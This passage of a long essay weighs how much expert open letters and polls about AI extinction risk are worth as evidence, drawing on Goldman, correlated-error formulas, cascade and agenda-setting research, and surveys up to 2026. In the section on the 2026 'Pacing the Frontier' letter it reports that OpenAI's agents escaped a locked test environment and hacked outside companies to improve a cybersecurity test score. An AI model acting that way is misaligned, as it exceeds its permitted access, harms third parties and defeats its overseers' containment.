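Even if every signer sincerely believed in the risk, 350 believers would not necessarily be better evidence than ten. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a novice who can't judge the arguments of two disagreeing experts and wonders whether to side with the one who has more supporters. He gave the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. The number of disciples doesn't make the guru's view more credible, just as a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

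Goldman gave a proof in terms of likelihood ratios. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

If two people, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H, the strength of their beliefs as evidence for H is the product of two ratios: [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]. The first ratio compares how likely X is to believe H if H is true with how likely X is to believe it if H is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y, given that X believes H.

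The left-hand bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds. If Y is a disciple who always agrees with X, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and any number of them would add no evidence.

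Y's agreement with X adds evidence for H only if Y is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false. If those probabilities are 80% and 60%, for example, the likelihood ratio is about 1.33. Goldman describes two ways Y can meet this condition. Y might reach the belief separately, perhaps by running a different experiment, or might listen to X's reasons, look for objections X had not considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. He thinks it may be reasonable to presume that scientists are at least partly independent in this sense, because they tend to criticise one another's work.

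David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that non-independent opinions are not worthless in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He granted that the economics of information cascades shows something true behind Goldman's principle, but still gave a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey has also defended the importance of numbers, and Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, survey the dispute. The central idea in these replies is that people can be good at judging whom to follow. A disciple's careful choice of guru is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if the disciple now believes everything the guru says.

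For example, suppose two experts disagree about H, and a follower who looks at their track records picks the correct one 60% of the time. The follower will then side with the expert who believes H with probability 60% if H is true and 40% if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. If ten followers judged the experts separately and all picked the same one, their combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If all ten relied on the same newspaper profile, it would be close to 1.5.

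This counts against applying Goldman's conclusion to everyone who defers, but it doesn't refute his algebra, because a follower who chooses well is more likely to agree with a true claim than a false one. The evidence the followers provide is about the expert's reliability, so someone who already knows the track records learns nothing more from them.

Suppose a machine-learning professor signed the extinction statement largely because Hinton had. She would still have chosen to trust Hinton over LeCun, and she is much better placed than most people to make that choice, so her signature should count as some evidence. But every researcher knew Hinton's reputation, and if that was what persuaded those who signed, their judgements were far from independent.

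### What 350 opinions are worth

Most signatories were probably neither disciples nor fully independent. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what this does to the value of their number. Suppose that n people estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. If each estimate has variance σ², the variance of the average is

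σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With n = 350 and ρ = 0.2, this is 350/70.8, or about 5. It is about 19 if ρ is 0.05 and about 2 if ρ is 0.5. The result cannot exceed 1/ρ however large the group is, so at ρ = 0.2 all 31,810 signatures on the pause letter would also come to about 5.

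Nobody has measured ρ for either letter, and 0.2 is only an illustration. The formula also applies to averages of numerical estimates, whereas a signature is a yes or no answer, possibly to a different question from the one the reader has in mind. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the extinction statement contains exactly five opinions. But even a modest correlation, which might come from reading the same books and testing the same chatbot, removes most of the value of having many signatories.

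Variety among the signatories adds more evidence than additional signatures do. If the 350 people formed two equal groups that shared no errors with each other, and ρ were 0.2 within each group, they would count as almost 10 independent opinions instead of 5. This favours the extinction statement, whose signatories came from many fields. But specialists in climate or pandemics, who are the least likely to share the errors of AI researchers, also tend to know less about AI. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that everyone is equally accurate.

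### Were the companies marketing their products?

Some critics saw the industry signatures as evidence of commercial motives. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported criticism of the statement as hype that distracted from exploited labour and other present harms.

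One version of the charge is that a company that calls its technology dangerous is also calling it powerful, which attracts customers and investors. The other is that the companies want regulation that newcomers can't afford. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made the regulatory argument, saying that industry leaders had proposed rules that would further cement their own power. This argument had some basis, since Altman supported licences for makers of the most advanced models, and he and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international oversight agency the week before the statement appeared.

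But many of the signatories had no AI product to sell. Of the first 50 people on the Center for AI Safety's list, 20 were at companies that develop AI, such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Most of the others were academics, including a constitutional lawyer, a climate scientist and a pioneer of cryptography. Hinton had just quit his job at Google. Alarm about AI may bring academics grants, consulting work and attention, but marketing a chatbot isn't a plausible motive for most of them.

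The marketing version also fits the pause letter badly. Few people at the leading laboratories signed it, and the institute was asking those laboratories to stop work on their next products. Meta's absence from the extinction statement is harder to interpret. If signing were simply marketing, we would expect Meta's leaders to have signed, since they also had AI to promote. But Meta shared its models more freely than OpenAI did and probably had less to gain from licensing, so the regulatory version could explain why they didn't sign.

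Someone who fully accepts the charge can give the company signatures a likelihood ratio of 1 and ignore them. This barely changes the effective number of independent opinions, which at ρ = 0.2 falls from about 4.6 for all 50 names to 4.4 for the remaining 30. But the people with a commercial interest were also the ones who had seen unreleased models and internal test results, so an outsider who suspects their motives has to discard some of the best-informed testimony available. That seems a stronger reason for concern about the conflict of interest than the possibility that a few executives exaggerated.

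### "Pacing the Frontier"

Three years later, the main signatories were employees of AI companies. On 28 July 2026, a group of tech workers published "Pacing the Frontier" with 1,134 signatures, all from people at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures on 2 August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

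The signatories wanted the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That headline overstates the request. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary. A signature therefore doesn't show that someone wanted to slow development in July 2026, or that they expected extinction.

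These signatories could know things that most signatories of the pause letter could not. Employees may see models months before release, as well as failed safety tests and how much research the models already do. This is private evidence in the cascade model's sense, and a letter is one of the few ways employees can convey some of it without publishing confidential details. But each employee has direct access mainly to one company's systems, and many work in sales, design or other jobs where they learn little about risk.

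They had also just seen the same alarming news. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its model training. The incident was real evidence about whether companies can contain their systems, but everyone was reacting to the same evidence, so a thousand people who signed because of it provide far less than a thousand pieces of evidence. If the organisers began collecting names before 21 July, the incident can't explain the earliest signatures.

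Competition was another shared pressure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and staff, so its employees had reason to want a government to coordinate a slowdown. Reiner had this problem in mind in 2023 when he hoped the pause letter would give companies cover to slow down. An employee could sign for this reason while thinking a catastrophe was unlikely.

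These signatories worked for companies with AI products to sell, so they may have signed as a form of marketing. That explanation is less convincing because employees often own shares in their companies, and a real slowdown could cost them money. However, asking for tools that somebody might use later requires little sacrifice. Signing was probably also easier for Anthropic's staff because their chief executive had signed, and for OpenAI's staff because the company made a supportive statement, which Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace its development. Employees who signed were therefore not defying their company, and some may have felt that not signing would look odd.

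An outsider learns more from how the signatures are spread across companies than from the total. If the errors of colleagues at one company had a correlation of 0.5, a hundred of their signatures would provide slightly less evidence than those of two people at different companies whose errors were unrelated. After the July incident, even people at different companies probably shared some errors.

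## How attention changes judgement in the press and the public

Most people heard about the open letters from the news, if at all, alongside stories about chatbots, deepfakes and students cheating on essays. They couldn't test unreleased models and had few colleagues in AI whose views they could follow. Their opinions could still have changed simply because AI was suddenly getting so much attention, since a prominent subject can weigh more heavily in people's judgement even when they have learned nothing new about it.

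### How prominence can affect judgement

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, participants heard lists of names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Participants remembered more of the famous names, and 80 of the 99 who judged which sex had more names wrongly chose the sex with the famous ones.

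The heuristic usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame or news coverage, makes examples easy to recall. Nobody can remember an extinction caused by AI, but people may judge how likely an unprecedented event is by how easily they can imagine it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mentioned the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". If availability drives concern, people's estimates of the risk should rise with vivid coverage and fall as they forget it.

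Salience theory is about choices instead of beliefs. In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2012) proposed that people give too much weight to outcomes that contrast sharply with the alternative. The salience of an outcome x compared with an alternative y is

|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is a small positive number. People rank the possible outcomes by salience, and each step down the ranking multiplies an outcome's weight by a number δ between 0 and 1.

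Suppose someone is choosing between banning a technology, which is worth 0, and allowing it, which brings a gain of 1.2 with a probability of 99% and a loss of 100 with a probability of 1%. The expected value of allowing it is about +0.19. With θ = 0.1, the loss is more salient than the gain (0.999 compared with 0.923), so if δ is 0.7, the person treats the odds of the loss as 1 to 69 instead of 1 to 99. The value of allowing the technology then falls to about −0.24, and the person prefers a ban, but would still put the probability of the loss at 1% if asked.

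Salience could therefore raise support for restrictions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. In the original theory, salience depends only on the size of the gains and losses, so news coverage matters only if we also assume that it makes some outcomes stand out. That seems plausible for extinction, which many people had probably never considered when thinking about software. But the same assumption implies that stories about AI discovering medicines would make people too eager to press ahead with AI.

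According to agenda-setting research, the news mainly affects which subjects people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' emphasis on the issues closely matched the news media's, with a correlation of 0.967. On this account, more coverage of AI should make people consider it a more important issue but have much less effect on whether they think it is dangerous.

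A correlation can't show whether editors influenced voters or the reverse. *Setting the AI Agenda* summarises better evidence from Shehata and Strömbäck (2013), who found that Swedes came to see issues as more important over time when traditional news outlets covered them more, though not when the issues were low on the media's agenda.

Kasperson and colleagues introduced a broader framework, the social amplification of risk, in 1988. As *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) explains, the framework describes how a danger that experts consider minor can become a major public concern. Reports of the danger pass through "amplification stations", such as the media, governments and groups of friends, and each can strengthen or weaken the alarm. The public reaction should therefore depend on who passes the reports on, as well as on the danger itself. The framework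 is hard to refute because it can accommodate both a strong reaction and a weak one.

It also doesn't fit AI well, because many of the people raising the alarm were experts, though other experts were less worried. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments in AI. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave more weight to benefits relative to risks. Part of the disagreement was therefore about values, and better information might not remove it.

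To look for amplification in South Korea, Kim and Jung collected 56,468 news articles that mentioned generative AI between January 2023 and June 2024, and up to ten of the most popular reader comments on each. The six largest topics in the articles were all about business, products or investment, while the comments focused on complaints such as gaming regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news. Kim and Jung concluded that the media had amplified the risks of AI but that the effect mostly stayed within particular stations. The most popular comments may not represent what most readers thought, but these give little sign that readers simply adopted the press's priorities.

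None of these accounts requires anyone to feel pressure to conform. That distinguishes them from availability cascades, in which repetition also makes a claim socially risky to dispute.

### When attention leads to learning

People can't investigate everything, so ignoring a subject can be sensible. In the economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention (2003), people can process only a limited amount of information and choose how to use that capacity.

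Someone who thought in 2021 that powerful AI was a century away had little reason to spend a weekend reading about its dangers. After an hour with ChatGPT, she may think it could arrive within her lifetime, which makes the reading worthwhile. She might then read Russell's *Human Compatible*, published well before ChatGPT, and find its arguments convincing. Her opinion would have changed because she caught up on old evidence, though an observer might call it hype because the change came during a burst of publicity. Another reader might find the same arguments weak and become less worried.

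Prominence can itself also be evidence that a danger is real. If a real danger would have a 90% chance of reaching the front pages and a false alarm would have a 60% chance, front-page coverage multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 1.5. That adjustment should be made only once, and a reader who multiplies the odds by 1.5 again for the hundredth article is making the mistake of the naive herd.

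People who have just started paying attention to AI risk don't see a fair sample of the evidence. In a study of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI (Schwarz 2024, cited by Kim and Jung), videos that put more emphasis on threats to society attracted more views and comments. Viewers could learn true things from such videos and still end up too worried, because they would see fewer of the reassuring facts.

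Lee and colleagues (2024), whose work Brauner and colleagues review, found that people with more education and more knowledge about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. This is some evidence that concern doesn't come mainly from ignorance. People may become more worried as they learn about AI, although those who are already worried may also read more about it.

### What the press reported after ChatGPT

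In Ryazanov and colleagues' data, the average number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 842 afterwards. This is about 6.4 times as many, so the tenfold increase given in their abstract may be too high.

The researchers also studied how the articles described AI, using a program to label 49,120 sentences with "frames", or types of situation, such as making a statement, issuing a warning or being at risk. They then selected the frames related to danger, including deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

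Two annotators then read 400 randomly chosen sentences that contained a danger frame, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI was helping to prevent harm, or its role was neutral or unclear.

The share roughly doubled, but only among hand-coded sentences that already mentioned danger. Even allowing for that doubling, the growth in the number of articles made a bigger difference to what readers saw. Before the launch, these sites published about 50 articles a month with a danger frame (37.7% of 132 articles about AI), and afterwards about 377, or 7.6 times as many. The growth in articles about AI accounts for all but a factor of 1.2 of that increase. If people judge danger by how many alarming stories they can recall, they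 could have become more worried without journalists becoming much more alarmist.

Much of the change in tone came from reports of specific abuses, such as fraud. The share of sentences about danger that described very broad or unspecified threats also grew, from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these may have been about extinction, but a phrase like "the dangers of AI" is too vague to tell.

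The study ended on 31 May 2023, so the period after ChatGPT's launch includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the first reports of the extinction statement. The warning frame became three times as common, and articles referred more often to leaders and to what people had said. Journalists may have been reporting a real change in what prominent people were saying. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the shift.

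*Setting the AI Agenda* classifies 74 opinion pieces about AI that leading Swedish newspapers published between 2000 and October 2023. Short-term risks, such as racial bias in facial recognition, were central to 31 of them. Another 11 were about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential ones, and 32 did not argue about risk. The paper calls this last group a majority, but it is only 43% of the total. After ChatGPT's release, pieces about short-term risks increased the most.

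The long-term warnings also came from very few people. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces, and no politician, NGO representative or academic computer scientist wrote any. Counting these articles to measure how widely fears of extinction had spread in Sweden would partly measure one man's output. In both studies, the press wrote more about present abuses than about the end of humanity, so readers who took their concerns from the news should mostly have become worried about fraud, bias and misinformation.

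### Was it a moral panic?

Some writers saw the alarm about AI in 2023 as the latest in a long series of technology panics. Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro (2023), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued this in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describing a cycle in which alarm about a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Amy Orben (2020) had described a similar cycle, in which public alarm leads politicians to fund research, researchers start again from scratch, and the next technology arrives before they have settled anything.

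Sociologists usually define a moral panic by five features: growing concern, hostility towards whoever or whatever seems responsible, broad agreement that there is a threat, exaggeration of the threat, and a sudden onset followed by a fairly quick decline. Pollsters and media researchers can look for most of these, but whether people exaggerated the threat depends on how dangerous AI is, which the two sides dispute. Past alarms about radio and other technologies are a reason to give less weight to public anxiety about a new one, but they are not evidence about how AI systems behave.

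Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for early signs of such a panic in the Netherlands. They surveyed the same adults four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. They also analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from the same months. They estimated what coverage each person had seen by combining how often the person read each newspaper or news site with what it had published in the four weeks before each survey round.

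News coverage did affect whether people had heard of ChatGPT. The share of people who had heard of it rose from 56% in the first of these rounds to 88% in the last. The researchers' model predicts that, among people who had not yet heard of it, 54% of those with high exposure to news about it would learn of it by the next round, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. Participants rated how much it would affect society and whether the effect would be good or bad. Those whose newspapers wrote about it more negatively did not become more negative, and those who read more strongly worded coverage did not expect a larger effect. In the coverage itself, the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

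Dubèl and colleagues also report that, over time, people came to expect a smaller effect on society. That is doubtful, because the average rating rose from 4.83 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale between the first two rounds and was still 5.11 in the last. The increase probably doesn't show up in their models because they compare each answer with the same person's previous one, and first-round answers have no previous one. However, only people who had heard of ChatGPT gave ratings, so the increase in the averages may partly reflect the opinions of people who had just learned of it.

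Ratings of whether ChatGPT would make society better fell from 3.58 to 3.32 over the same two rounds, then recovered to 3.59. The second round took place in March and April, around the time of the pause letter, so there may have been a brief scare. The drop was small, about a fifth of the usual spread between people's answers.

The study covered only one country and one product, and people who feared future AI systems may have thought ChatGPT was harmless. The measure of exposure was also rough, which makes a real effect harder to detect, but it was good enough to detect an effect on awareness. The results fit agenda-setting better than a media-driven panic, since news coverage made people aware of ChatGPT without noticeably changing their opinion of it. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that a panic might still come later, for instance once more children use chatbots.

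### Public opinion from 2021 to 2025

The Pew Research Center has the longest regular series on American attitudes to AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% in August 2023. It then barely changed, at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

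This is the clearest sign that public concern rose in 2023. The timing fits both the surge in news coverage and people's first experience of a capable chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether attention or learning caused the rise. The plateau is more informative, because concern neither faded within a year or so, as it would in a short-lived panic, nor grew as much more capable systems came out. The lack of growth may be partly due to the survey question, which gave people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 no way to report becoming more concerned.

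Pew's question is also about daily life, so a person can be more concerned than excited because of job losses, privacy or spam without having any view on extinction.

It looks as though most Americans were prepared to say that AI might endanger humanity before either open letter appeared, and that the share has changed much less since then than the amount of news about AI. In January 2023, before the letters, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015. The poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May 2023 and the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026 both gave figures just above 60%. These polls used different wording and surveyed different groups of people, so small changes between them mean little.

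The 2023 Rethink Priorities polls showed that agreeing that AI is a risk when a pollster brings it up is very different from naming it unprompted or ranking it above other problems. Brauner and colleagues conclude from earlier research that most people worry more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Attention rose sharply again in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of AI and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. The next day, the polling firm Public First began a survey for Politico. It questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain.

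Between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the survey. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

These survey results come from a single moment, so they can't show that concern spread, although Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* described them as a panic that had begun in Silicon Valley and spread across the West. The survey also took place just after the kind of news that, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) pointed out, might be expected to alarm people. Without answers to the same question from a quieter month, nobody can tell how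 much of the 63% in the United States was new.

Reuters/Ipsos had earlier figures for one of its questions. By 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 people in the September poll, the three-point change could easily be chance. Yet 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. If attention alone had a large and immediate effect on judgement, it would probably have shown up in these figures, although the question was about AI's present effects and not its future dangers.

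Other polls asked about different aspects of concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll on the pace of development by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The American results are easy to confuse, so the table lists each question separately.

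| Subject of the question | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | Public First for Politico |
| AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac |
| Whether AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62% of voters said yes | Reuters/Ipsos, October |
| AI's present effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | Reuters/Ipsos, September |
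| Pace of development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | AP-NORC |
| Pausing or continuing development | 48% pause, 31% continue | Public First for Politico |
| Slowing development down | 55% good, 13% bad | Reuters/Ipsos, September |

The answers about survival depend heavily on the wording. Someone can be concerned about a threat they consider very unlikely, which may be why Quinnipiac's figure is the highest. A "moderate" risk of destroying humanity might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. At least 15% of Americans in the Politico poll saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. Some may have thought a pause would only help China, and others may not have meant their first answer very literally.

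CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Supporters of different parties disagreed more about policy than about the danger itself. In the Politico poll, 17% of Donald Trump's voters and 17% of his opponents' voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 44% of Trump's voters wanted a pause, compared with 58% of his opponents' voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. People may take their views on regulation partly from their parties.

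Younger people seem to be more worried about AI despite being more familiar with it. Boston 25 News reported more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and a May 2026 poll covered in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that younger Americans also report using AI more. This counts against the idea that alarm fades as people get used to a technology. But the same poll found younger people somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so familiarity may ease some worries and not others.

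These polls are much weaker evidence about the public's priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults called it highly important for the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, but they rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. Quinnipiac found more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Even Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned *Terminator*, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. None of the questions in the table made people weigh AI against inflation, health care or crime, so the answers can't show whether AI has moved up the public's list of important problems. Agenda-setting research predicts the largest effect on that list.

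## Opinions held in private and voiced later

A computer scientist who told colleagues in 2021 that AI might kill everyone had more to lose than a truck driver who says so to a pollster, because the colleagues might have thought the scientist gullible or felt that their work was under attack. If enough researchers kept quiet for reasons like these, some of the alarm of 2023 came from people saying aloud what they had thought for years.

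The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views under social pressure. Depending on their department, this pressure can lead researchers to sound more or less worried about AI than they are. Researchers who stay silent can give much the same false impression.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. For example, a lecturer whom nobody has understood asks for questions, no hands go up, and each student concludes that the others followed the lecture. Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance, but each can occur without the other. Employees may all praise the boss's plan even though they know their colleagues dislike it too. People can also misjudge one another because a subject never comes up.

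### One threshold in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. Suppose all of them privately think AI is dangerous, and each person's threshold is the number of others who must say so in public before that person will. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first. One speaker is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, two are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

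Suppose that the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person speaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to speak. The number of speakers falls from 100 to one, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Private opinion is the same in both groups, but someone who counted only the people speaking would think that the first group was alarmed and the second contained one eccentric. If one person in the second group became slightly bolder, everyone in it could suddenly start speaking. A sudden shift in what people say publicly therefore need not reflect a large change in private opinion. ChatGPT might have made everyone a little bolder by making AI an ordinary topic of conversation. If each silent person in the second group needed one fewer person to speak first, all 100 would speak.

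The example is finely balanced, and real groups may not be. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. Suppose each silent person in the stalled group has a 1% chance every week of speaking out, however few others have spoken. The chance that at least one of the 99 speaks out is 63% in the first week and over 99% within five weeks. A second voice is enough to bring in everybody else, so the silence would soon end. A silence of many years is therefore hard to explain this way unless most people will speak only after many others have.

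In an information cascade, later people's choices reveal nothing about their private evidence. In Granovetter's example, as adapted here, everyone who voices concern is worried, so the number of people who do is good evidence of what the group believes, and only the timing is misleading. But once voicing a concern becomes comfortable, people who don't share it may start voicing it too.

In an invented example, 30% of a profession is worried about AI. At first, 2% of the worried people and 0.1% of the others voice concern publicly. Later, speaking becomes easy and even a little fashionable, and 20% of the worried people and 10% of the others do so. The share voicing concern has risen from about 0.7% to 13%, although nobody has changed their mind. Nine in ten of the early speakers were worried, compared with fewer than half of the later ones. Someone who risked their reputation to warn about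 AI in 2015 therefore gave better evidence of sincere belief than someone who repeated the warning in 2023, when doing so was less risky.

### When repetition makes a claim believable

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined social pressure with Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic. They describe an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which people keep expressing a claim, and the claim seems more plausible because they hear it so often.

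A striking event usually starts the process. Some people who know little about the subject then accept the claim because others seem to believe it, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others endorse it, or stop objecting to it, to win approval or avoid censure. This is a reputational cascade, and it can spread even among people who privately think the claim is false. Each group makes the other larger, because people who are only going along look like believers to anyone trying to learn from them. As objections disappear from public discussion, newcomers hear more of one side.

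Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples include companies that publicise huge damages awards to win support for changes in liability law, and environmental groups that draw attention to Chernobyl. An entrepreneur's motives may be selfish, altruistic or both, so the term doesn't imply bad faith. The organisers of the extinction statement fit the description because they wanted to make experts' concern widely known. A company that publicised AI's medical successes to prevent regulation would fit it too.

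Kuran and Sunstein look most closely at campaigns they consider costly mistakes, such as the scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. But they also say that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy and starting debate about old problems that people rarely discuss. Their list of availability cascades includes both McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights. The process can amplify true warnings as well as false ones, so concern about AI could have spread this way and still be justified. If it did spread this way, people should look for evidence that doesn't depend on how often they have heard the claim. Kuran and Sunstein propose remedies with the same purpose, including expert review of regulations and a public database of scientific information about risks.

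The Dutch survey of 2023 shows little sign of such a process. People's opinions of ChatGPT did not follow the tone of the news they read. However, few members of the public have a reputation that depends on their opinion of AI. Social pressure should matter more among researchers, and two projects questioned hundreds of them in the months before ChatGPT's release.

### What language researchers expected their colleagues to think

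*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2022, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of contentious statements, then predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree. A large difference between predicted and actual agreement would be a sign of pluralistic ignorance.

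One statement was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Others were about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers deliberately left that term undefined, but it usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
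| AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Scaled-up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

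Half a year before ChatGPT, more than a third of the survey respondents who took a side thought an AI catastrophe was plausible. This is the best evidence in the survey that concern already existed. But respondents did not, on average, underestimate how many of their colleagues held this view.

Respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views on other subjects. They greatly overestimated faith in scaling, meaning the use of more data and computing power, and underestimated the share of colleagues who thought poorly of the field's research by 19 percentage points. In an earlier and longer account of the survey, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) suggested that critics of the field's standards might be less likely to voice their views in public. If fear of catastrophe had also been common but rarely voiced, we would expect a similar gap between the predicted and actual shares of researchers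 who held it.

Part of the gap on other questions may have come from respondents who didn't know the answer and guessed near 50%. Such guesses could also hide a real underestimate of concern about catastrophe, by pulling the average prediction up towards the true figure. This is less likely given the results for six other statements that had between 30% and 42% agreement. The average prediction for them was about 38%, almost the same as for the catastrophe statement, so respondents don't seem to have underestimated concern about catastrophe more than other views with similar support.

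An average prediction can be accurate even when many individual guesses are not. Respondents chose from five bands, such as 20–40%, and Michael and colleagues treated each answer as the middle of its band. On government regulation of NLP, 41% of respondents agreed and the average prediction was 35%, but 31% of respondents had chosen the lowest band, 0–20%. Similarly, some researchers may have thought that almost nobody shared their fear of catastrophe, while others may have overestimated how common it was.

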